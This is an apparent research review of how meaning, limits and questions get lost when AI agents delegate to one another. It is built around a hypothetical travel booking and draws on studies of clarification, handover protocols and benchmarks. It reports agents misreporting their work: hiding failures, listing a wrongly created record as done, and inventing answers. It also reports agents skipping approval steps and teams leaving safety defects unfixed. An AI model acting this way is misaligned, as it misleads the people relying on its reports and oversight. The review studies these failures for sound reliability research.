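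*Maat* (2026), which proposes fixed checks at the handovers between agents, calls this kind of calculation "useful only as intuition" because real agents reuse the output of earlier ones, so their errors aren't independent. Agents that share a model are especially likely to make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, where the agents either all lose the meaning or all keep it, the chance of loss stays at 3% however long the chain is. Shared errors can therefore make the formula overstate how often a chain goes wrong.

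But they also make a mistake harder to catch. If the assistant and the booking agent run on the same model, both may assume that a traveller leaves from head office. In the three-agent chains, agents repeated the view they received in 76% of cases when the sender used the same model and in 53% when it used a different one. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found a similar pattern in debates, where agents discuss one question over several rounds. Teams built on one model had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more trouble recovering from errors.

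### Repairs and harmless losses

The formula also assumes that a lost meaning never returns. If each later agent has a chance r of restoring it, the formula becomes

chance of loss after k hops = ε/(ε + r) × [1 − (1 − ε − r)^k].

With ε = 0.03 and an equally hypothetical r of 0.2, the chance of loss is 9.5% after five hops and 12.1% after ten, and it levels off at about 13%. Even a modest ability to repair errors would keep the chance of loss from growing much in a long chain.

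Real chains repair some errors. In the experiment with three-agent chains, agents received a view that differed from their own reading of the evidence in 366 of 576 handovers. They changed it in 42% of those cases and returned exactly to their own reading in 22%. Ma and colleagues found that in 60 of the 96 runs where information had drifted, the workflow caught the error before it reached the customer.

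However, an agent needs evidence to correct an error. The agents in the three-agent chains had their own evidence about each case, whereas a payment agent that sees only a fare and a price can't tell where the employee lives. Errors may also be harder to correct further down the chain. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false statements through a pipeline for financial analysis in which each agent saw only the previous agent's text. The probability that a false statement escaped correction rose from 24.6% at the first boundary to 89.3% at the last. Without a check, 60.7% of the false statements survived, and a check at the end lowered this only to 58.4%. By then, agents had turned specific figures into general prose that the check could no longer compare with anything. So r isn't constant, and a check near the start of a chain is probably more useful than one at the end. An agent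 with access to the staff records could still correct the airport at any hop.

Some losses don't matter. If "near the venue" becomes "within 1 km", the employee may still get exactly the hotel they wanted. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful debates, so an error often doesn't ruin the result. However, a wrong framing that persisted through the discussion appeared in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones. An early guess about what the employee wants is more like a wrong framing than an arithmetic slip, though these results come from debates rather than delegation.

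Some parts of a brief are also more likely to get lost than others. *MasDrift* (2026), which tests whether subagents respect a user's limits, describes a pattern in which the goal survives every handover while the limits weaken or disappear. A single value of ε therefore can't represent both "Sydney", which would probably survive ten handovers, and "check with me before spending more than $400", which might not survive two.

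### What orchestrators add to a query

In experiments with real chains, orchestrators turned guesses into instructions. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents that searched the web themselves with orchestrators that had no web access and had to send each search to a second agent, the executor. The orchestrator and executor ran on the same model. The executor started with a fresh context and returned only its final answer. The orchestrator had no tool for asking the user a question.

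In one set of tasks, a request listed five titles and asked when each had come out. The request apparently didn't say that the titles were books, since the researchers counted "book" or "novel" in a delegated query as an added detail. The orchestrators often added this detail from memory. When GPT-5 had to delegate, it specified the medium for up to 98% of the older titles. This usually worked for titles it knew, but its knowledge ended before the newest books appeared.

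For *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told the executor to find the release year of the Lord Huron song of the same name. The executor answered 2015, which was correct for the song but wrong for the user's question. For *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, GPT-5 asked the executor for a film or short film. The executor saw the right book three times in its search results but still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator adopted that answer. An agent may thus follow a false detail in its brief even after seeing evidence against it.

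The next table shows how often an orchestrator that added the medium got it right, and how accurately the same model answered the questions about 2026 books when it worked alone and when it had to delegate.

| Model | Added medium right, older books | Added medium right, 2026 books | Accuracy alone, 2026 books | Accuracy with delegation, 2026 books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 6% | 0.91 | 0.60 |
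| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 21% | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-30B | 69% | 22% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Single agents also added wrong details to their searches. When Claude worked alone and specified the medium of a 2026 book, it was never right, yet it answered 90% of the questions correctly. A single agent can correct its guess because it sees both the guess and the search results that contradict it, whereas an executor sees the guess only as part of its instructions. This is consistent with the handover causing many of the wrong answers, though the study didn't isolate the effect of the added details.

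Across all four sets of tasks, which also covered economic growth, Nobel laureates and consumer products, forced delegation made almost no difference on older facts. On newer facts, single agents averaged 0.75 and delegating agents 0.66. Giving the orchestrator the option to answer from memory didn't help, with an average of 0.64.

Wrong guesses explain only part of this gap. On questions about economic growth in 2025, which named the countries and the year, GPT-5 scored 0.89 alone and 0.35 when it had to delegate, partly because websites sometimes blocked access and executors didn't report it, so the orchestrator repeated a request that was bound to fail. Across all tasks, when a page blocked access, single agents answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation. Telling executors to report such failures raised GPT-5's score on the growth questions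 from 0.35 to 0.44 but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.73 to 0.64.

A ban on adding details could also block helpful ones. In one case, an orchestrator correctly named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, which helped the executor find the right book. Stojanovska and colleagues suggest that agents may need to learn through training how to pass on evidence and failures. A more modest change, which they didn't test, would be to separate the user's own words from the orchestrator's additions in every brief, so that the executor knows which parts it may question. Their chains had only one handover between agents, so the results can't show how losses build up over several handovers.

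### How often the problem is an unasked question

The best-known attempt to count what goes wrong between agents is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 1,642 traces, or records of complete runs, from seven popular multi-agent frameworks. They closely analysed 150 traces to develop MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure. Human annotators applied the list consistently, with an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled the traces on a larger scale.

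"Fail to ask for clarification" made up 6.8% of the failure labels. The share of runs with this failure may differ, because one run can have several labels. A label shows that a failure occurred in a run, but not whether it caused the bad result.

The 6.8% probably understates how often trouble begins with an unasked question. An annotator reading the exchange between the booking agent and the payment agent would see no sign that either should have asked about Melbourne. The question should have been asked at an earlier step, and even there the assistant's brief looks confident and complete. The traces also come from systems from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may ask more or less often.

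The result may also depend on how much the agents share. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that in the systems behind MAST, the agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. It studies teams in which each agent holds private information, and it divides the failure to ask into narrower types, including the lead agent staying silent and a request going to the wrong agent. In some runs, the lead declared a document missing without asking the colleague who held it. The Sydney assistant would make the same mistake if it concluded that no home address was on file without asking the agent in charge of staff records.

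Many other failures at a handover have nothing to do with a missing fact. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines cases in which an upstream agent has already established that a step needs approval, but the next agent treats the missing approval as no obstacle. *AgentAsk* (2025), a method for inserting questions between agents, sorts handover errors into four types. For a delegation chain, the most useful distinction is whether a question could have supplied something that the agent lacked:

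| What goes wrong | Example from the Sydney trip | Would a question have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent fills in a missing fact | The assistant writes "from Melbourne" | Yes, if it asked the employee |
| An agent overlooks a colleague who has the fact | The assistant never contacts the agent that keeps the staff records | Yes, if it asked that agent |
| An agent weakens a limit | "At most $400" becomes "a cheap fare if possible" | No, the assistant already knew the limit |
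| An agent hides a failure | The booking agent can't open the hotel's website and books another hotel without saying so | No, it needed to report the problem |
| An agent ignores a problem outside its task | The payment agent sees that the flight lands after the conference and pays anyway | Not necessarily, because it already knew enough to object |

Training an agent to ask better questions would mainly help with the first two.

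### When nobody checks the whole result

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studies the last failure in the table. In the main experiment, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The brief asked for a program that catches at least 95% of cases and costs at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose a balance. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a project manager divided it among eight coding agents. In the basic team, the coders could not message the manager or each other.

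Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent with the same model. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, five for Opus 4.1 and about one for Sonnet 4.6, so more capable models had larger gaps on this task. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

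To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the agents' transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, or to try to fix it once they discovered this. Some agents described a problem and said another agent should deal with it. Others argued that it didn't need fixing, or said nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

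They then tried several ways of organising the team. The table shows how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the basic team, averaged over the five models, and how much of that gain was associated with more testing, discovery and fixing.

| Arrangement | Additional cases caught | Share of the gain linked to testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
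| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work and gave it to every coder. The document hardly affected how often agents tested the program, so it probably worked by making them more cautious. Only the two measures together reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent.

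Other plausible remedies did not reliably help, including reviewing each coder's work and requiring coders to take safety concerns to the manager. The group chat gave the coders a place to ask questions, but its average gain was not statistically significant. A channel for questions is therefore not enough if no agent takes responsibility for looking at the whole result.

The percentages in the last column don't prove that less checking caused the gap, because the researchers observed how much the agents checked but didn't control it. On the recommender task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the difference between teams and single agents, and a safety lead alone had little effect. The study used only Claude models. The teams had one manager and eight coders, so the study tests how agents behave when they share out a job, but not how a guess is passed down a long chain.

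In the Sydney chain, the equivalent of a safety lead would be an agent that compares the final booking with the employee's original request and has permission to stop the payment. Passing the original request along with every brief would let the other agents make the same comparison. Nobody has tested either measure on guesses of this kind, but both would reveal that the employee never mentioned Melbourne. The agent that noticed would still have to get the right airport from the staff records or from somebody further up the chain.

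## How a question is passed back up a chain of agents

A subagent that notices a missing fact usually can't ask the person who knows it. In the Sydney case, the booking agent deals only with the assistant. Its question about the departure airport has to go through the assistant to the employee, and the answer has to come back the same way. For this to work,

1. the booking agent's instructions and tools must allow it to ask,
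2. a channel must carry the question to the assistant and mark it as a question, so that it doesn't look like a finished result,
3. the assistant must know the airport or pass the question on to the employee, and
4. the booking agent must be able to stop and then continue once it has the answer.

An agent that isn't allowed to ask questions will guess or give up. If it can ask but puts the question at the end of a long report, the assistant that delegated the task may overlook it. If the work can't pause while the agent waits, the answer may arrive after the agent has already acted, for example by buying a ticket.

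### When an agent in the middle makes up the answer

The hardest failure to notice occurs when the assistant gets the question, doesn't know the airport, and answers "Melbourne" anyway. The booking agent then mistakes the guess for the employee's answer and has no reason to ask again. The closest evidence on how often this might happen comes from *PersonaCUABench*, whose simulated users also answered on somebody else's behalf and usually added details that were not in the task.

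Suppose the assistant passes the question on with probability r. Otherwise it answers with its own guess, which is right with probability p, just like the booking agent's. Asking then costs

q + (1 − r)(1 − p)L

on average, and guessing costs (1 − p)L. Asking is therefore cheaper when

r > q / [(1 − p)L].

If a question costs $10, a guess has a 70% chance of being right and a wrong guess loses $200, then asking through one agent is worthwhile when r, the chance that an agent passes the question on, exceeds one sixth. If two agents stand between the asker and the employee, both have to pass the question on, so r² must exceed one sixth and r must be above 0.41.

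These thresholds are low because a question is much less trouble than a wrong ticket. But the formula treats an invented answer as no worse than the booking agent's own guess. An invented answer is worse if the booking agent would otherwise have reported its guess as an assumption, because the employee loses that chance to correct a mistake.

### Protocols that carry questions

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents from different developers work together. According to Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, they can do this without access to each other's internal state. The booking agent therefore can't search the assistant's memory for the airport. When it asks, it has to explain why it needs the airport, because the assistant can't see its reasons.

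An agent that needs more information marks its task "input-required". The agent that assigned the task replies under the same task number, as the A2A project's overview describes, and the task can then be completed. Because a question has its own status, separate from "completed" and "failed", software can recognise it without interpreting the text.

However, the state covers only one handover, so when the booking agent's task enters it, the assistant still has to either ask the employee or answer by itself. AG2's *Advanced*, a guide to a framework for building agents, shows where developers can set up that choice. When a remote agent asks for input, AG2 calls a function that the developer has written and continues with whatever the function returns. In the guide's example, the function asks a person at a keyboard, but a developer could also have a model answer. AG2 also leaves the question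 out of the final response, so someone who reads only the result won't learn that a question came up.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to outside tools and data. The program that offers a tool is the server, and the software on the agent's side is the client. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), a part of the specification dated 28 July 2026, describes how a server can question the user. If the Sydney booking went through such a server, it would work like this:

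1. The agent calls the booking tool without an airport.
2. The server replies that it needs input. The reply contains a message explaining why and a description of the fields to fill in.
3. The client shows the user a form. The user can submit it, decline, or close it without choosing.
4. The client repeats the original call with the user's response, and the server finishes the booking.

The server can also include a token in its reply, which the client sends back so that the server can pick up where it stopped. Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, a guide for Python programmers, sums up the design as "Return, don't call back". Körbächer (2026) explains in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* that in earlier versions, the server sent its question in the middle of the call, which stayed active until the client responded. The new method suits slow human answers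 better because no call has to stay open until the employee answers.

A server may send questions only if the client has declared that it supports them. Otherwise the server has to fail, continue without the information or use a default. Under the specification, servers should also be prepared for refusals, for example by offering an alternative after a "decline" and asking again later after a "cancel".

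"Accept" is supposed to mean that the user explicitly approved the answer. But the server receives only that word and the submitted values, so it can't check whether a person filled in the form or an agent did it for them.

The Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editors, gained a similar feature in July 2026. According to the protocol's *elicitation stabilized* (2026), agents can now show users a form or send them to a secure web page. The agent sends the question directly over a connection that stays open, so the client doesn't have to repeat a call.

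These documents all describe what the software can do, but not how agents use it. In the experiments by Trinh and colleagues, agents with a working tool for asking questions seldom used it until their instructions changed.

### Whether subagents in coding tools can question the user

Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* explains that the company built Claude Code's AskUserQuestion tool to improve the agent's ability to ask questions. Anthropic's November 2026 documentation lists this tool among those that Claude Code removes from subagents, even if a developer has explicitly granted them. An earlier copy of that documentation, *Create custom subagents*, says such tools depend on the interface or state of the main conversation. The exception is a fork, a type of subagent that receives exactly the same tools as the conversation that started it.

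An ordinary subagent can still put a question in its final report. The main agent can then resume the subagent or send it a follow-up message, so its earlier work isn't lost. Subagents that run in the background, which is the default, also keep a tool for sending messages, which may let them ask a question before they finish.

A subagent's question therefore normally reaches the user only if the main agent passes it on. This can save the user time, because the main agent may already have the answer or can combine questions from several subagents. However, the main agent can also make up an answer.

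*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in Codex and Cursor, where a main agent hands out work and subagents return short summaries. This description doesn't establish whether a subagent in those tools can also question the user directly. The paper's experiments ran without human involvement, so they don't show what happens to a question either.

### What agents did when a colleague told them too little

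In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested delegation chains in a simulated company. Their benchmark, EntCollabBench, has 300 tasks and 11 agents in six departments, including IT, human resources and engineering. Each agent can use only the systems its role allows and must hand other work to another agent, which sees only what the first agent writes in the request.

The standard instructions for the eight agents that operate company systems forbid them to ask the user for any information. If a mandatory field is missing, an agent must report an error and stop. Every final reply must list what was done, what was not done and what went wrong, so an agent can pass a question back up the chain only as an unfinished item or an error.

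In one case, an agent received a request to work on an article for the company's knowledge base, but the request didn't include the text. The agent asked for it, but the upstream agent ended its run without supplying it, and the task failed. The upstream agent could probably have answered, because Yu and colleagues had checked that the user's original instruction contained all the values needed for the correct solution.

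Other agents stalled or filled the gap themselves. A developer agent was supposed to copy database code from a file on the company's shared drive into a new file, but it never fetched the code and wrote a placeholder comment before handing the work on. Another agent reported that it didn't have the required content and substituted generic instructions. Downstream agents then worked with a file that existed but contained the wrong content.

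In one failure to resume, an agent asked the testing agent to edit a file on a branch that didn't exist yet, and the testing agent failed. The first agent later created the branch but never resent the request.

The success rate of the agent that maintains the knowledge base also suggests that incomplete handovers do harm. This agent did its part correctly 64.4% of the time when it started the task itself, compared with an average of 45.7% when another agent started it and 34.4% when that was the human resources agent. The tasks that other agents started may also have been harder, and some of the failures happened because no colleague ever contacted the knowledge base agent. Yu and colleagues don't report how often agents asked, stalled or invented content, so the cases show how questions can fail but not which failure is most common.

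Even if the instructions had allowed agents to ask a person questions, the time limits would have been an obstacle. An agent waited at most 400 seconds for a colleague, and a whole task could take at most 1,000 seconds, so an answer after seven minutes would have been too late.

### AgentAsk: questions at every handover

*AgentAsk*, by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), uses a separate small model, the clarifier, which reads each message between agents and can ask an agent a question before the work continues. The system therefore doesn't rely on the receiving agent to notice a gap.

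The design is based on an audit of 824 logs from multi-agent systems. Annotators judged every message between agents, whereas MAST labels whole runs. They agreed well, scoring 0.84 where 1 is perfect agreement, and sorted the errors into four types. The table shows how common each type was in the audit and in the later experiments, and how often a single question from the clarifier was enough.

| Type of error | Example from the Sydney trip | Audit | Experiments | One question enough |
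|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap | The brief gives no cabin class | 29.1% | 36.8% | 82.5% |
| Referential drift | "The hotel" means the venue to one agent and the lodging to another | 27.3% | 20.7% | 58.3% |
| Signal corruption | The brief gives the wrong conference date as a fact | 36.8% | 30.9% | 75.4% |
| Capability gap | The payment agent has to interpret the travel policy | 6.8% | 11.6% | 49.5% |

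A guess can turn a data gap into signal corruption. If the assistant leaves out the airport, the booking agent has a data gap, but if the assistant wrongly guesses "from Melbourne", the same missing fact appears as signal corruption. The share of data gaps in the audit may therefore understate how many errors began with a missing fact.

At each handover, the clarifier decides whether to ask, which agent to ask and what to ask. It aims for the highest expected success on the task while keeping the average cost of its questions within a budget. Lin and colleagues first trained it to imitate a stronger model's decisions, then used reinforcement learning with this reward for each handover:

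reward = α × result − λ × max(c − 1, 0) + format bonus

The result is 1 if the clarifier asked and no further question was needed, −1 if it asked and another question was needed, and 0 if it didn't ask. The count c tracks recent questions, so the second term penalises frequent asking. The constants α and λ weight each part. A further reward depends on whether the whole system solves the task, and its influence grows during training.

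If one question is enough with probability s, the clarifier's average reward for asking is 2s − 1. The rates in the table give 0.65 for a data gap and −0.01 for a capability gap. The clarifier therefore has an incentive to ask about missing facts, but almost none to ask when the wrong agent has the job.

However, "enough" means only that no follow-up question was needed. If the assistant invents an answer and confidently replies "Melbourne", this part of the reward could still count the gap as closed. Only the reward for the finished task can penalise the invented answer, and only if the training data include the right airport.

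Lin and colleagues added the clarifier to four existing multi-agent systems and tested them on mathematics, general knowledge and short programs. The other agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older model. AgentAsk raised average accuracy by 3.29 to 3.45 percentage points, depending on the system. The abstract reports a gain of up to 4.69% with less than 10% extra time and cost, but the 4.69% gain came from using GPT-5 as the clarifier, which is much slower and more expensive. The next table compares several clarifiers on school mathematics problems in one of the four systems.

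| Clarifier | Accuracy | Extra time | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.26% | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.62% | 18% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5 | 95.10% | 29% | 34.0% |
| AgentAsk, imitation only | 93.99% | 5% | 5.3% |
| AgentAsk, full training | 94.86% | 8% | 4.9% |

AgentAsk gets most of GPT-5's gain here at about a seventh of the extra cost. The gain of 1.6 points is only slightly larger than the score's standard deviation of 1.48, as reported by Lin and colleagues, but AgentAsk also improved results in every other combination of system and test.

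The separate rewards for individual handovers seem to matter. On short programs, the system scored 79.04% without a clarifier and 83.55% with AgentAsk. When Lin and colleagues rewarded the clarifier only for the final result, the system scored 79.66% and took 23% more time than without a clarifier. In Li and colleagues' training experiments, a model rewarded only for its answer hardly learned to ask. Lin and colleagues' clarifier had already learned to ask by imitation, but without the handover rewards, its questions improved the score only slightly.

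These results come from real handovers between agents, with no person involved. The clarifier asks other agents, so it can recover only what some agent still knows or can work out. That is often enough for a mathematics problem, because the original problem states everything needed for the answer and agents lose details only when passing it on. In the Sydney chain, a clarifier could recover the conference date from the assistant, but it could recover the airport only by reaching an agent with access to the staff records. If no agent knows where the employee lives, the system needs a way to ask the employee.

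### Required fields in a brief

A brief in ordinary prose can omit the departure airport and still look complete. If a form has a required field for the airport, the software rejects the form while that field is empty, so no agent has to notice the omission. MCP's forms work this way. The server marks fields as required and can limit the answers to a list, such as economy or business class.

The same mechanism can't catch every gap:

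| Gap in the Sydney brief | What happens with a form |
|---|---|
| The assistant leaves the airport empty | The software rejects the form |
| The assistant guesses Melbourne | The form passes |
| The form already contains Melbourne as the default | The form passes unless somebody changes the default |
| The assistant enters "near the venue" in a text field | The form passes, and the phrase is still ambiguous |
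| The employee needs a step-free room, but there is no field for it | The form passes |

Default values are a particular risk because the Model Context Protocol recommends that clients fill them in before the user sees the form. If the brief doesn't name an airport, the user may formally approve a default one without reading it. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts and may treat filled-in forms similarly.

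MCP's forms also allow only simple, separate fields. A form can't collect a list of travellers with an airport and a date for each one, so the server has to get that information as free text or over several rounds of questions.

A required field can even encourage guessing if an agent doesn't know the answer and has no way to say so. The form could allow "unknown" as an answer and add a second field for the source of each value, such as the employee, the staff records or an assumption. The booking agent could then see that Melbourne was the assistant's assumption. An agent could still enter the wrong source, however, and neither MCP's standard response nor the fixed reply format in EntCollabBench has a source field.

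The approval tasks in EntCollabBench give agents an option similar to "unknown". Agents that review finance, legal and procurement requests can return "documents required" instead of approving or rejecting, and they must then name what is missing. Some test cases leave out a field on purpose to see whether the agents notice. The best model got 80% of the single-step approval tasks right, but this figure covers all decisions, not just those with missing information.

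Specific fields in a brief catch more omissions than broad headings do. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, recommends that every brief, including one for a subagent, cover the outcome, context, boundaries and evidence. An assistant that follows this advice by writing two sentences about the conference under "context" may still leave out the departure airport. A "departure airport" field would catch the omission, but the form's designer has to know in advance that flight bookings need one. Forms therefore suit repeated work such as travel bookings better than tasks that nobody has done before.

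Reply forms have the same weakness. An agent in EntCollabBench was supposed to update an incident record. It searched for the record with the wrong kind of identifier, and when the search failed, it created a new record and listed that under "done". In another task, an agent tried to add a meeting to a calendar that didn't exist and got an error. Its final reply listed the email it had sent and the article a colleague had updated, but didn't mention the meeting.

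## What guessing and asking cost when the original human cannot be reached

Even when agents pass a question up the chain correctly, the person who can answer it may be unreachable. Agents often run overnight or inside another company's systems, and that person may be asleep, on leave or not connected to the agent that needs the answer. The booking agent in the Sydney case then has to guess, wait or leave the task unfinished.

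### Three ways to be out of reach

The employee may be away only temporarily, for example on a long flight. A question will get an answer eventually, so the main drawback of asking is the delay. An answer that comes after the fare has gone up, or after the conference, is much less useful than one that comes in ten minutes.

The booking agent may also have no way to reach the employee, either because it lacks a tool for asking or because its instructions forbid questions, as they did in Yu and colleagues' simulated company. Waiting is then pointless, because the employee doesn't know that anyone needs an answer. Who can fix this depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. An employer that runs both agents can give the booking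 agent a way to reach the employee. If a travel company runs the booking agent, it and the employer have to agree on a way, and in an open environment there may be nobody to make that agreement with.

In other cases, only an intermediary can answer. The booking agent can reach the assistant, but the assistant can't or doesn't contact the employee. This situation is easy to misjudge because the booking agent gets a quick reply, which the assistant may have made up.

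There is little experimental evidence about any of this in delegation chains. The agents in the chain experiments by Yu, Stojanovska, Lin and their colleagues had no person to question. None of these studies varied both the number of hops and the availability of the human, so they can't show how the two together affect results. The closest measurements come from a single agent whose questions got no reply.

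### A single agent that gets no reply

In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four harnesses on the complete and incomplete versions of their 48 tasks, three times each, for a total of 20,160 runs. Each run could last at most 300 seconds. The example briefs in the paper don't warn the agents that nobody will answer, so the results show what happens when questions go unanswered, but not how agents behave when they know in advance that the human is away.

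The next table gives the share of runs in which agents completed the task, respected its constraints, did both, and asked a question. The last column is the estimated rise in success, in percentage points, if somebody had answered.

| Brief | Completed | Complied | Did both | Asked | Estimated gain from answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 6.6 |
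| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 6.6 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 9.6 |
| Constraint vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 3.1 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2 |

When the goal was missing, agents rarely violated a constraint, and in 80.0% of runs they neither violated one nor finished the task. A person who comes back to such a run has lost time but has nothing to repair.

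When the brief lacked a constraint, by contrast, agents completed slightly more runs than with the full brief, but every completed run broke a rule that the original human cared about. This gap is the more dangerous of the two for someone who can't supervise the agent, because they come back to finished work with no sign of a problem.

Agents asked a question in almost a third of the runs with a missing goal. Nobody answered, and about 95% of those runs failed. Runs without a question did little better, with the published rates implying that only about 16% succeeded. Asking therefore seems to have done little harm on these tasks, although agents may have asked mainly when the task was hard to guess.

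Many agents also stopped without asking. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at GLM-5.3 running in Codex, using 47 of the tasks. With the goal missing, 112 of its 141 runs ended unfinished but without a violation. The agent had asked a question in 55 of those runs and not in the other 57. If the human is away, they can at least learn from a question what the agent needs when they return.

Longer searches didn't make up for the missing goal. The median run used 58,400 tokens, down from 74,300 with the complete brief, probably because many agents gave up early. But the longest tenth of the runs used at least 288,900 tokens each, up from 195,200 with the complete brief, and 82% of those long runs still failed to finish the task.

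### What answers would have been worth

To estimate the value of answers, Huang and colleagues scored every run that contained a question as if the agent had started with the complete brief. The estimate leaves out the user's time and the wait for a reply. It also ignores anything the agent did before it asked, so an agent that opened a forbidden file and then asked a question is scored as if it had never opened it.

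A person who is away can't give such an answer, so the 24.1 points for missing goals are probably a high estimate of what agents lost because their questions got no reply.

The gain for missing constraints is much smaller than for missing goals mainly because agents seldom asked when a constraint was missing. An agent with no instructions about its goal can see that something is wrong, but it has no reason to ask about a rule it has never heard of. Agents' questions reached only 4.2% of the success they could have recovered for missing constraints, compared with 37.0% for missing goals. In the runs where agents did ask, the estimated success rate rose by fairly similar amounts, from zero to 64.8% for missing constraints and by about 75 percentage points for missing goals.

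How often agents asked also depended on the harness. The table's first three columns of figures are asking rates, and the last two are success rates across all six incomplete briefs. The rates for the two single gaps are averages of the published figures for the five models.

| Harness | Asked, all incomplete briefs | Asked, goal missing | Asked, constraint missing | Success without answers | Estimated success with answers |
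|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 10.7% | 24.7% | 3.2% | 22.2% | 29.6% |
| NanoBot | 9.5% | 30.0% | 0.8% | 16.2% | 23.0% |
| NullClaw | 26.6% | 51.8% | 12.5% | 19.9% | 36.0% |
| OpenClaw | 8.5% | 20.8% | 3.2% | 20.7% | 25.8% |

NullClaw stands out, while the other three harnesses differ from each other less than the models do. NullClaw's effect depends on the model. DeepSeek's v4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked more in OpenClaw (19.4%) than in NullClaw (10.5%). NullClaw also asked about complete briefs more often than the other harnesses did, by 6.3 percentage points on average, so some of its questions were unnecessary. The harnesses differ in memory, permissions and other settings, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters.

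Codex's success rate was 2.3 points higher than NullClaw's when questions went unanswered, but NullClaw would lead by an estimated 6.4 points if they were answered. For work during office hours, a company might therefore prefer a harness that asks readily, but it might choose differently for overnight work. The comparison is only suggestive, because the 2.3-point difference may have nothing to do with questions.

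### Scoring agents on rules they never received

One objection to the constraint results is that the agents broke rules nobody had told them. One task asked for three possible meeting times and a draft invitation. The complete brief forbade the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets, and the validation tool's description stated that it exposed credentials and wasn't needed. For the version with the constraint missing, Huang and colleagues removed the ban and changed the description to "Get the complete validation packet for this task". They also told the agent to use any validation material that seemed useful, so an agent that opened the packet was doing what its brief suggested.

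The 4.7% compliance rate therefore does not measure carelessness, and a careful human assistant with the same brief might have done no better. At least in this example, the wording also invited the agent to use the restricted material, so a brief that only left out the ban might have led to fewer violations.

The original human's loss is the same whether or not the agent was at fault. In these results, agents usually followed the rules they had. In a comparison limited to 33 tasks where both kinds of restricted tool were available throughout, GLM-5.3 in Codex exposed sensitive data in 0 of 99 runs when the brief was complete, 56 of 99 when the constraint was vague, and 98 of 99 when the constraint was missing.

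A downstream agent in a delegation chain would be in much the same position if an upstream agent dropped a limit while rewriting the brief. This is an inference, since AM-Bench has no handovers. If it holds, better questions would do little to recover lost limits, because nothing in the downstream agent's brief would show that a limit was missing. Copying the original human's limits into every brief would be an easier protection, and it would still work when the human can't be reached.

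### What a question costs over several hops

When an agent knows it lacks a fact, the basic rule for when to ask can account for the length of the delegation chain. The figures below are illustrative because no experiment has measured them.

As before, the booking agent guesses the wrong airport 30% of the time, and a wrong ticket costs $200, so guessing costs $60 on average. Suppose every hop between the agent and the employee costs $10 in time and effort, and each hop carries the question up and the answer back with probability 0.8. If the question or the answer gets lost, the agent guesses. Asking over k hops then costs

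10k + (1 − 0.8^k) × 60.

The last column of the table shows how reliable each hop would have to be for asking to cost no more than guessing.

| Hops to the employee | Cost of relaying | Chance of getting the answer | Average cost of asking | Reliability needed per hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | 80% | $22.00 | 17% |
| 2 | $20 | 64% | $41.60 | 58% |
| 3 | $30 | 51% | $59.28 | 79% |
| 4 | $40 | 41% | $75.42 | 90% |

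The booking agent, which has to go through the assistant, is two hops from the employee and should ask. A payment agent below it is three hops away, and its question saves only 72 cents on average. One more hop makes guessing cheaper. In general, asking over k hops is worthwhile when

kq < r^k × (1 − p)L,

where q is the cost of a hop and r is its reliability. Each added hop raises the left side and lowers the right.

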